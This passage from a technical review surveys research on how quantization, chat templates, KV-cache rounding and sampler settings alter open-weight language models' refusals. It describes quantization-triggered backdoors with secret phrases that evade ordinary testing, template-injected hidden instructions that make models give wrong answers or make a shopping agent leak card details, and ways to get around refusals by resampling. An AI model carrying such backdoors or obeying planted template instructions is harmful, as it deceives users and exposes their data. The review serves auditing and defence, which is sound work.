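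But their problem was easier than testing a chat model, because a content filter makes only a few kinds of decision and the testers could cover them all. An attacker can also add a second condition, such as a secret phrase in the prompt. In *All-in-One*, Zhan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer in Chinese when a prompt contained a certain three-word phrase, but only after quantization. The Q4_K_M build answered in Chinese 78% of the time when the prompt contained the phrase and 0% of the time when it didn't. An ordinary test of that exact build would have found nothing. Searching the reference checkpoint for secret phrases would also have failed, because the phrase had no effect at full precision.

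Inspecting the weights also seems unlikely to reveal these attacks. Liu and Yan compared statistics of their attacked checkpoints and clean models, including the number of weights close to a rounding boundary, and the values agreed to three or four significant figures.

In tests by Egashira and colleagues, adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them restored the original level of code security. The right amount of noise differed between models, and too much reduced capability. This defence seems unlikely to work against *All-in-One*, whose training uses random noise as a stand-in for quantization, so the added noise could itself trigger the bad behaviour. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) and *ReQOR* (2026) each propose a method that tries to repair the model. The *ReQOR* method is intended for defenders who don't know whether their model is compromised or what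 it might do.

### Limits of the evidence

Several separate groups have made this kind of attack work, but only on small models. Liu and Yan tested models of up to 9 billion weights, the k-quant and *All-in-One* experiments stopped at 8 billion, and Dardini and colleagues used models of about 1 billion. None of these studies tested a model close to the size of gpt-oss-120b. A larger model has more weights to adjust, so there is no obvious reason the attack would fail on one, but that is a guess until someone tests it.

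The attacks can also lower a model's scores at full precision. Dardini and colleagues' translation models lost 5 to 6 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations. The *All-in-One* jailbreak version of Llama 3.1 8B kept about 91% of the original's benchmark performance on average, a much larger loss than a typical Q4_K_M build causes. A user might notice such a drop by comparing the checkpoint with the model it was based on. But fine-tuned models often lose some general ability without any attack, so a lower score would not prove one. In the k-quant experiments, the full-precision scores barely changed.

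All of these attacks are laboratory demonstrations, and none of the researchers reports finding a model altered this way in public circulation. Liu and Yan state that they don't claim any public checkpoint is poisoned, and Dardini and colleagues did not measure how common such models are. Quite possibly none exists outside research, since an attacker has simpler options, such as altering a chat template. But the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because people who test models only at full precision would not find one.

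## Changes in safety behaviour from ordinary quantization

Most quantized files presumably come from people converting untampered checkpoints in good faith. Some audits of these ordinary builds find almost no change in safety behaviour, while one found a build whose refusal rate fell by 68 percentage points. Their results are more consistent in showing that a build can score well on ordinary benchmarks and still differ from the original in its refusals.

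### Good quality scores, missing refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested the usual shortcut of checking only a build's quality. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, drawn from six models of up to about 7 billion weights in GGUF types from 2 bits upwards and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar ran each combination on 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts, including plainly harmful requests and jailbreaks. One quality measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer.

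Kadadekar looked for builds whose quality had improved or stayed within 2 points of the baseline while refusals had fallen by at least 10 points. Nine builds met both criteria, and someone who checked only quality would probably have approved them all. Their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points, and seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B, for example, had exactly the same BERTScore as the original but refused 20.9 points less often.

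| Format | Builds tested | Builds that kept quality but lost refusals | Largest change in refusal rate, by judge model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The last column uses labels from a judge model, while the losses of 12 to 68 points come from a more direct count of refusals, so the maxima differ. The choice of measure affects the result for at least one of the nine builds. The Q3_K_S build lost 13.6 points on the direct count, but no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points by the judge model's labels. Kadadekar also had a second, stronger judge relabel 11,470 items. It agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and all nine builds stayed in the same category.

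The AWQ and GPTQ results may be confounded. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in Ollama and the others in different software, and the baselines appear to belong to the GGUF series. If so, the AWQ and GPTQ builds differed from their baselines in runtime, and perhaps in chat template, as well as in their weights. Both of these builds of Llama-3.2-1B gained more than 8 points of BERTScore, which would be a strange effect of rounding alone. This makes it harder to attribute the whole loss of refusals to quantization, but judging safety from quality scores is still unreliable, because the scores did not reveal the loss.

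Kadadekar also correlated each quality measure with each safety measure across the builds of a model. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. Each correlation is based on only a few builds, and with six models, mixed signs are likely even if quality and safety are unrelated. In that case, though, a quality measure still couldn't substitute for a safety measure. Kadadekar limits the conclusion to small models, English prompts and single-turn conversations, and notes that both judges were language models, which could miss the same problems.

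### How much changes by chance

Even a very good quantized copy gives different replies from the original when they are compared one at a time. Kaya made 8-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B and gave each one harmful requests, with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already supplied. Only 8%, 35% and 7% of the replies, respectively, matched the original's token for token. The judge model's verdict changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts. Yet the overall rate of harmful replies moved by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, because changes from safe to harmful and from harmful to safe nearly cancelled.

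Kaya attributes the changed verdicts to greedy decoding. A tiny change in the model's scores can change one early token, and the rest of the output then diverges. The runtime added no randomness, since rerunning the same 16-bit weights reproduced the text exactly for both models Kaya checked.

A prompt that the original model refuses and the quantized copy answers is weak evidence of a general change, because an ordinary 8-bit build would also answer some prompts that the original refuses and refuse some that it answers. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which a model refuses a request at 16 bits and writes a complete attack payload at 4 bits (NF4). *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tracks similar changes when the runtime rounds its stored record of the conversation.

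The paired shift, which is the difference in a rate when both versions get the same prompts, is more useful. Suppose that out of 562 prompts, 33 produce a harmful reply only from the original and 68 only from the copy. The shift is (68 − 33)/562, or 6.2 percentage points. If quantization had no overall effect, each of those 101 prompts would be equally likely to fall in either group, so a tester can calculate how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven.

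### Two shifts in opposite directions

Those numbers are Kaya's actual result for the standard 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B in the conversion tool mlx-lm. When each reply was prefilled with eight tokens of a compliant answer, the original model continued into harmful content on 18.0% of requests and the 4-bit build on 24.2%. The other two models showed no significant change in this test. Kaya specified the main tests before collecting the data, but kept the plan in a private repository rather than a public registry.

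Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without seeing which build had written each reply. For Qwen2.5-3B, these labels give a much larger shift of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Most of the disagreement with the judge model concerned replies that hit the 128-token limit. The judge tended to count a reply only if it contained the harmful content, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. The direction of the shift therefore seems fairly secure, but its size is uncertain.

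Forcing the start of a reply is a sensitive way to detect weaker refusals, but most people don't use chat models that way. In a second test, Kaya sent 400 jailbreak prompts and let the models write the whole reply. The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. The 8-bit build didn't differ significantly from the original.

This doesn't mean that quantization made Llama safer. The 4-bit build also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, up from 9.5%, so it seems to have become warier of the style and no better at recognising harm. (Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.)

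A test of 200 jailbreak prompts can easily mislead, as the results for Qwen3-4B show. On a first set of that size, the model's 4-bit build complied 10.0 points more often than the original, so an audit using only those prompts would have reported a large loss of safety. On the 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

Quantization can also raise or lower the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured this rate on XSTest's 250 safe prompts. The average refusal rate across all the models barely changed, from 18.6% at 16 bits to 19.1% at 4 bits, but four models changed significantly. The rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 5.2 in Llama-3.2-1B, and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.2 in SmolLM2-360M.

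### The pattern of the rounding error

Shifts like Kaya's have two possible explanations. Refusal might be fragile, so that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding pushes a given model in the same direction. Or the direction might depend on exactly how each weight was rounded. If the first explanation is right, we could learn a good deal about a model's other 4-bit builds by testing one of them.

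To separate the two, Kaya built models with artificial errors. If W is the original weights and E is the rounding error, the quantized model's weights are W + E. Kaya tested models with weights

$$W + aE$$

for several values of a. Take a weight of 0.053 that rounds to 0.06, so that its error is +0.007. Half the error (a = ½) gives 0.0565 and double the error (a = 2) gives 0.067. The mirror image (a = −1) gives 0.046, which is just as far from the original but on the other side. Kaya also made three versions that shuffled the errors among the weights in each block of 64, and three that replaced them with random noise of the same overall size.

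| Version | Qwen2.5-3B: change in harmful continuations (points) | Llama-3.2-3B: change in compliance with jailbreaks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the rounding error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Actual 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Double the rounding error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirror image of the error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six shuffled or random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six shuffled or random errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |

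The shuffled and random errors were as large as the real one, but their average effect was close to zero, and the mirror image had an effect in the opposite direction. This fits the second explanation. For a small error E, the change in a model's tendency to refuse is roughly g · E, where g lists how sensitive that tendency is to each weight. Reversing E reverses the change, and doubling E doubles it. An error unrelated to g could shift the tendency in either direction, so the effects of many such errors would average out to about zero.

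Scaling up the same error produced a larger shift, but you can't predict from the size of an error which direction the shift will go, or whether a particular build will shift noticeably at all.

Six random errors per model is a small sample. Neither mirror-image result is significant by itself, though each differs clearly from the result for the real error. For Llama, the three shuffled versions alone averaged a shift of −4.8 points, almost half the real shift, so some of that model's change may be a general response to disturbance.

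Real builds follow the same pattern. An AWQ build of Qwen2.5-3B reproduced most of the shift (+4.8 points), but an AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B did not (+1.0). Q4_K_M did not shift either model significantly (−1.2 and +2.5). The number of bits doesn't explain the difference, because Q4_K_M uses 5.00 bits per weight for Qwen2.5-3B, the same as an mlx-lm build with smaller blocks that shifted by 4.1 points.

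Kaya's experiments also give cleaner evidence than Kadadekar's that quality scores don't track safety changes, because the runtime stayed the same. Kaya measured how much probability each version assigned to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. Llama with half the rounding error lost only 0.005 nats per token on this measure, against 0.038 with the full error, yet its jailbreak compliance rate fell by 5.8 points. An MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B lost more on this measure than the standard 4-bit build but showed no shift in the forced-start test.

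Examining a model's internal activations can't yet replace testing its behaviour either. Earlier research found a direction in these activations that largely controls refusal. Kadadekar found that this direction was nearly the same in every AWQ and GPTQ build examined as in the 16-bit model, even in builds that refused far less often. Kaya found that activations had shifted along the direction in the two builds whose behaviour had changed, as expected, but also in several builds whose behaviour hadn't.

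### Why audits disagree about the same model

If each build has its own rounding error, audits of different builds can disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) compared 24 settings using four benchmarks and human assessment, and also found that the effect of a quantization method depends on the model. Audits differ in other ways too, and comparing results for the same model helps to separate the causes of disagreement.

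*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested 4-bit NF4 versions of several Qwen3 models on 313 forbidden requests. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested two of the same models, quantized with a different 4-bit method, on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) both tested an AWQ build of Gemma-7B-Instruct.

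| Model and build | Test | Harmful replies, original | Harmful replies, 4-bit build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, NF4 | *Silent Alarm* | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, INT4 | *Jagged Robustness* | 56.7% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, NF4 | *Silent Alarm* | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, INT4 | *Jagged Robustness*, general-purpose judge | 14.7% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, INT4 | *Jagged Robustness*, SORRY-Bench's own judge | 35.9% | 44.1% |
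| Gemma-7B-Instruct, AWQ | *Q-resafe*, one sampler setting | 10.4% | 17.9% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct, AWQ | Critical-weight study, HEx-PHI prompts | 9.3% | 8.7% |

The most dramatic number in the table probably reflects general damage to the model rather than a loss of refusals in the usual sense. When Agnihotri and colleagues checked the replies of the 4-bit Qwen3-1.7B for repetition, they classed 42% as incoherent, up from 3% at 16 bits. The model's score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. This build was badly damaged, whatever the judge counted as compliance, and an ordinary quality check would have caught it.

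Their 4-bit Qwen3-4B remained coherent, so it is a better test of safety. The increase from 14.7% to 19.0% means 57 harmful replies out of 300 instead of 44, and they warn that they have no confidence intervals or repeated runs. The increase was larger on a benchmark of requests to deceive, from 42.7% to 53.7%. However, an AWQ build of the same model answered 11.0% of unsafe SORRY-Bench requests, fewer than the original. They also showed that it is possible to search for text that widens the gap between the original and quantized versions when added to a prompt.

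For the unmodified Qwen3-4B, changing the judge and prompt setup raised the measured rate from 14.7% to 35.9%, a much bigger difference than quantization made. Judges can also count broken output as successful attacks. SmoothQuant, a method that rounds intermediate results as well as weights, broke Gemma-7B-Instruct so badly that it produced only invalid or irrelevant text. In two of the tests by Al Hakim and colleagues, the automatic classifiers scored this text as a 100% attack success rate. The researchers excluded the build from their later analysis.

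Searching for refusal phrases can also miss refusals. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. It responds to dangerous questions by first pointing out that the request is illegal, then offering an alternative. Because it never used the expected phrases, the search gave it a refusal rate of zero. Comparing two versions of a model under the same judge removes some of these errors, but only if both write in a similar way.

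Sampler settings also affect the measured change. Chen and colleagues report that attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 0.3% of the time before quantization and 42.4% of the time after AWQ, but these figures come from different tests. The 42.4% is the worst result from a set of unusual sampler settings. Under the same setting, attacks on the original model succeeded 25.1% of the time, so the like-for-like increase is 17.3 percentage points, which is still large.

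Some of the highest attack success rates in *Q-resafe* come from methods that train the model further while quantizing it. QLoRA, one such method, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate to 42.3% with harmless training examples and as high as 85.3% with harmful ones. Further training can weaken refusals even without quantization, so these results are little evidence of how safety changes when a volunteer only runs a conversion command.

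Nearly all of these audits used English prompts, but Al Hakim and colleagues also tested Korean and Arabic. For Llama-3.1-8B under GPTQ, the share of safe replies fell from 83.3% to 78.7% in English but from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic. Some of the Arabic decline could come from nonsensical replies instead of harmful advice, because the researchers counted invalid replies separately from safe ones. An auditor could have judged the same build safe or badly degraded depending on the test. Its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions dropped from 76.5% to 34.7%, but its rate of harmful replies to two sets of English prompts rose by less than 1.5 points.

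Some disagreements between studies have no clear explanation. Kadadekar found that an AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B had a refusal rate 22.7 points lower than its baseline, whereas Kaya's AWQ build complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original model. The two studies used different prompts and software, and possibly different calibration text. Knowing the quantization method also guarantees little about how a build will behave. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B failed so completely that Kaya had to discard it.

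### Where the audits agree

Eight-bit builds usually stay close to the original. Kaya and *Measurement Artifacts* found no significant 8-bit change after correction, and Kadadekar's Q8_0 builds moved by at most 2.6 points. In *Silent Alarm*, 8-bit rounding changed the refusal rate on dangerous prompts by no more than about 3 points in any model. In *Q-resafe*, however, the 8-bit AWQ build of Llama-2-7B-Chat failed 39.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the original under the same sampler setting, which is hard to reconcile with the other results.

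Q4_K_M has also done well so far. It changed refusal by at most 2.7 points in Kadadekar's six models and had no significant effect in the two that Kaya tested. But Kaya's builds didn't use an importance matrix, although many published files do, and Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after the full set of safety checks. Neither tested a model above about 7 billion weights.

The risk seems to rise below 4 bits. The largest changes Kadadekar measured in GGUF files were at 2 bits. In *Q-resafe*, attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat quantized with a method called AQLM succeeded 18.5% of the time at 4 bits, 28.6% at 3 bits and 40.1% at 2 bits. At 4 bits, neither a quality score nor the bit count has reliably predicted which way a build's safety behaviour will shift.

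### Protecting refusals during quantization

Two of the audits also propose repairs. Chen and colleagues give the same prompts to the original and the quantized model, then train the quantized model to prefer the original's replies, adjusting only the weights that matter most for safety. Training on harmless text brought the attack success rate for 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat down to 1.8%, close to the original's 0.3%. For AWQ, they skip the training and keep the safety-critical weights at 16 bits.

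Al Hakim and colleagues use a similar idea. They estimate how strongly each weight affects safety and fairness compared with general ability, keep the top 60% at 16 bits and round the rest to 4. On the AWQ build of Llama-3.1-8B, this cut harmful replies on one English benchmark from 6.0% to 4.3%, compared with 6.1% for the original. The share of safe replies in Korean rose to 66.1%, compared with 15.2% for the original. These are improvements, but they show that the method didn't preserve the original's behaviour, so a test of the original would be a poor guide to this build too.

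The repair also gives up much of the memory that quantizing saves. Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits takes 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, before counting the scales. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 11.2 GB, so a user with room for it could instead run a plain Q8_0 build, which takes 8.5 GB. Keeping only 20% at 16 bits would take about 6.4 GB. In their tests, this version still gave fewer harmful replies than the original, although its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell by 2.7 points.

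## Runtime, chat template and sampler settings

Two people can run the same GGUF file and get different behaviour, because the chat template, runtime and sampler settings also affect the reply. Changing any of these can alter a test result, sometimes by much more than ordinary 4-bit quantization would.

### What a chat template does

A language model continues text, so a program first has to use a chat template to turn a conversation into a single string. Suppose the conversation has a system message, "Answer in one sentence", and a user's question, "Why is the sky blue?" The template writes a marker that opens the system's turn, then the system message, then a marker that closes the turn. It does the same for the question with the user's markers. It finishes with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the most likely continuation is an answer.

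Each model family has its own markers, and a model learns to act as an assistant by training on text that contains them. Fogel and colleagues note that the wrong format can degrade a model or stop it from generating properly. They also cite the earlier paper *ChatBug*, which found that deploying a model with a different format from the one used in training can make it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

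Real templates also handle tool descriptions, reasoning modes and images, so developers write most of them in Jinja2, a general-purpose templating language with loops, conditions and functions for editing text. The runtime executes the template every time it builds a prompt, and the output can depend on conditions the user never sees, such as the current date in Llama's template. In 2024 the researcher Patrick Peng disclosed that a template could run arbitrary code on the user's computer through llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python. An update fixed this vulnerability by restricting what templates can execute, but a restricted template still controls everything the model reads.

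### Hidden instructions in a template

Fogel and colleagues tested what an attacker can do with that control alone. They took 18 models with 1 to 72 billion weights, left the weights unchanged, and altered each template to add a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a certain ordinary phrase. In one experiment, the instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the phrase.

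With the original template and no phrase, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average. Adding only the phrase, or only the altered template, changed accuracy by less than 2 points on average. With both, accuracy fell to 14.8%. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, while Qwen3-4B's fell only from 90.0% to 67.6%. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better are more vulnerable because the hidden text looks like a legitimate system instruction, but they say they haven't established the cause.

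All 18 models ran on llama.cpp. The researchers repeated the test with three of them on Ollama and on two runtimes common on servers, vLLM and SGLang. Under attack, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was between 2.4% and 7.6% on all four runtimes. Switching between them gives no protection, because each executes the template before the model computes anything.

The same method worked on agents, which are models that act through software tools. In one demonstration, a shopping agent sent test credit-card details to the researchers' server as soon as it reached the checkout page, then completed the purchase normally. It did this in all four trials that reached a checkout and in none of the three that didn't. Seven trials is a small sample, but the researchers also hijacked agents in two larger benchmarks, where success rates varied a lot between models.

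The researchers uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face, and its security scan of a representative file raised no warning. The scanners look for malware and unsafe file loading, but this template was plain text that used only standard features of the template language. The researchers had reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025, and the company replied that it was not a vulnerability in its platform. The developers of LM Studio, a desktop application for running models, replied that users are responsible for choosing models they trust.

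Fogel (2025) reported in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* that a repository's page on Hugging Face displayed only the chat template from its first GGUF file. A user who checked the page could therefore see a clean template and still download a Q4_K_M file that contained a different one.

A test of the exact file will miss this attack unless the tester happens to trigger it, as with the quantization-conditioned attacks that use a secret phrase. A tester who replaces the file's template with the developer's will remove the attack without noticing it. But a template is readable text, so this attack is much easier to find than one hidden in billions of weights. A user can extract the template and compare it line by line with the developer's, and Fogel and colleagues published a tool for doing so. Their main worry is false alarms, because honest organizations often edit templates, for example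 to add their own system prompt. Signing templates would at least show who made the edit.

### What a survey of GGUF files found

In *Trust at Inference Time*, James Hodgkinson of the data-analysis company Splunk describes a search for such templates in public files. Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models from more than 2,500 accounts in January 2026. The scanner read only about the first 20 MB of each file, which is enough to get the metadata. Hodgkinson then removed duplicates and looked for templates that differed from the ones shown in their repositories. The differences were in style or structure, or reflected the needs of another runtime, and none looked malicious.

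This is good evidence that poisoned templates were not common in early 2026. It is weaker evidence that there were none, partly because two counts of the site's templates differ widely. Hodgkinson reports 24 distinct values of the main template field and about 50 templates worth inspecting in total. Three months later, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on the same site. Neither source explains the gap, and the site's growth can't account for it, since the number of repositories rose by only about 15% between the two counts.

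The most likely explanation is that they counted different things. Hodgkinson first reduced the data to about 1,200 distinct records by removing repeats and "structural noise", then grouped those into about 50 templates. Fogel and colleagues don't describe their method, but a count of exact texts would treat two templates as distinct even if they differed only by a single space. Coverage probably matters too, because Hodgkinson analysed metadata from roughly 156,000 files, about one per repository, whereas Fogel and colleagues' count refers to repositories holding 1.8 million files. If Hodgkinson's survey covered only one file per repository, it would have missed an attacker who put a clean template in that file and an altered one in another.

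### The same weights, a sixth of the tool calls

Templates and runtimes also go wrong without an attacker. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM with the 4,000 requests that Moonshot uses to check third-party hosts. Many of these requests should lead the model to call a tool. The model made 1,286 successful tool calls on Moonshot's own service, but 218 on vLLM with the weights Moonshot had published.

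The engineer traced the loss to three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The template needed a particular option to write it, and vLLM, as a security measure, passed on only the options that the model's code explicitly declared. Without the marker, the model often just continued the conversation as plain text.
- When an earlier message had no text, vLLM converted the empty text into a list. The template expected plain text, so it printed the list's programming notation into the prompt.
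- The part of vLLM that reads tool calls rejected any call whose identifier deviated from Moonshot's format. Moonshot's own service avoided most such deviations by renaming old identifiers before the model saw them.

After Moonshot corrected the template files, successful calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls were still invalid, some because the model tried to call tools that weren't included in the request. Moonshot's service blocks such calls with a separate component that restricts which tokens the model can generate, and vLLM had no equivalent.

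The weights didn't change, and the engineer didn't measure refusals. But the missing marker would affect any conversation, including one in which the model should refuse. It is also the kind of format mismatch that *ChatBug* associates with weaker refusals.

Changing runtimes does not usually cause such failures. In Fogel and colleagues' test with unaltered templates, each of the three models' factual accuracy varied by at most 2.2 points across the four runtimes. If a runtime supports the model properly, switching to it probably makes little difference on easy questions, but the risk is higher for a newly released model with an unusual template.

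### Rounding the record of the conversation

A runtime can also quantize the KV cache, which is separate from the weights. For every token in a conversation, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the layer compares a query from the current position with all the earlier keys, and the results determine how much of each value it mixes in. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the runtime stores them in the cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

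The cache grows with the conversation. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and for each token every layer stores 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value. At 16 bits per number, the cache takes 32 × 2,048 × 2 ≈ 131,000 bytes per token, so a conversation of 32,000 tokens takes about 4.2 GB, nearly as much as the Q4_K_M weights. Storing the cache at 4 bits would cut this to a little over 1 GB. Many runtimes offer this setting, and the model file does not show whether the user has turned it on.

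In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, three researchers at Stanford and Caltech kept the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the cache. They sent 520 harmful requests to each of 11 models and counted the requests that each model refused before the rounding but complied with after it.

| Model | Refusal rate, 16-bit cache | Refusals lost at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits | At 2 bits |
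|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 94.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% |
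| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0% | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |

Every model lost at least half of its refusals at 2 bits and very few at 8 bits. Between those settings, the losses varied widely from model to model, and a user can't tell from a model's size or family which setting is safe.

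The researchers call the 4-bit result for Mistral-7B a silent failure, since its perplexity rose by only 3%. This seems overstated, because they count the refusals lost but not those gained. Mistral-7B refused 63.1% of the requests with a 16-bit cache and 61.9% with a 4-bit one, a drop of only about 1.2 points. It lost about 50 refusals and gained about 44, which is mostly the kind of two-way change that Kaya found even in 8-bit builds.

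Qwen-2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 99.0% to 10.0% at 4 bits, but a user would notice the damage, because its perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000. The judge's labels may not mean much for the output of such a broken model. By those labels, the same configuration also refused 97.2% of XSTest's *safe* prompts. Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is a better example of a loss that a user might miss. Its refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 74.6%, while its perplexity rose only from 5.3 to 6.7.

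The 8-bit results are more worrying for someone choosing a runtime setting. The table comes from simulated rounding to evenly spaced values, in which Qwen-2.5-7B lost 0.2% of its refusals at 8 bits. When the researchers ran the model in vLLM with a real 8-bit floating-point cache, it lost 7.1% in one format and 30.3% in a less precise one. As with weights, the loss depends on the quantization method as well as the bit count. At 4 bits, a finer-grained method called KIVI reduced the same model's loss from 90.3% to 13.8%, and keeping just the first two layers of the cache at 16 bits reduced it to 1.9%.

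All of these models had 16-bit weights. Someone who runs a Q4_K_M file with a 4-bit cache has rounding error in both the weights and the cache, and the table doesn't show how the two combine.

### Temperature and top-p

Once the model has scored every possible next token, the sampler converts the scores into probabilities and draws one. If token *i* has score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

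$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two openings are plausible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts to comply, and that the refusal scores 2 points higher. At a temperature of 1, the model starts a refusal 88% of the time. This rises to 98% at 0.5 and falls to 73% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches p, and discards the rest. With top-p at 0.8 and a temperature of 1, the refusal's 88% probability is already above the threshold, so the model always refuses. If the sampler first raises the temperature to 2, the refusal's probability falls to 73%, so the compliant opening stays in the draw and the model complies about a quarter of the time. A test report therefore has to give both settings.

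Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion weights, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose five labels were not all the same.

| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
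| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

A higher temperature made the models less consistent, but it did not make them comply more often overall. Compliance was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1.0, which Larsen thinks may reflect less coherent replies. The inconsistency was concentrated in unclear cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, 89% of requests that mentioned copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the requests about self-harm.

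The labels changed even at temperature 0, where the sampler makes no random choices. Larsen attributes this to tiny differences in how graphics processors add numbers and to the judge's inconsistency. Kaya got identical text when rerunning 16-bit weights in different software. This variation therefore depends on the runtime and hardware, so a tester has to measure it.

Refusals weaken at more extreme settings. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at a temperature of 2.0, far above normal use. On average, the models still refused 91.9% of the requests they had refused under greedy decoding, with results from 84.0% to 97.9% depending on the model and prompt set. Retrying helps users get around refusals, however. When the researchers drew ten replies to each refused request, at least one was a coherent non-refusal for 14.5% to 38.2% of requests, depending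 on the model.

They also looked at why this happens. Qwen2.5-7B opened 87 of its 91 greedy refusals to one set of harmful requests with the same few words. At a temperature of 2, 43% of its replies to refused requests differed from the greedy wording within four tokens, although many of these still refused in other words. They propose that the runtime generate the first few tokens greedily, return the greedy reply if it starts like a refusal, and otherwise start again at the chosen temperature. This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3%. Someone running a model on their own laptop can turn this fix off, so it only helps if whoever runs the model wants it.

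Most people never change these settings, so the defaults matter. In 2025 both llama.cpp and Ollama used a temperature of 0.8 unless the user or the model's files set another value. Moonshot recommends 1.0 for Kimi K2 Thinking, while Kaya and many other safety testers use greedy decoding. The default temperature may therefore match neither the developer's recommendation nor the safety test. Judging by Larsen's results, the gap between greedy decoding and 0.8 probably matters more than the gap between 0.8 and 1.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single reply matched the majority label 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding but 90.3% at a temperature of 1.0. Testers who want results for realistic settings therefore need several replies per prompt.

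### System prompts

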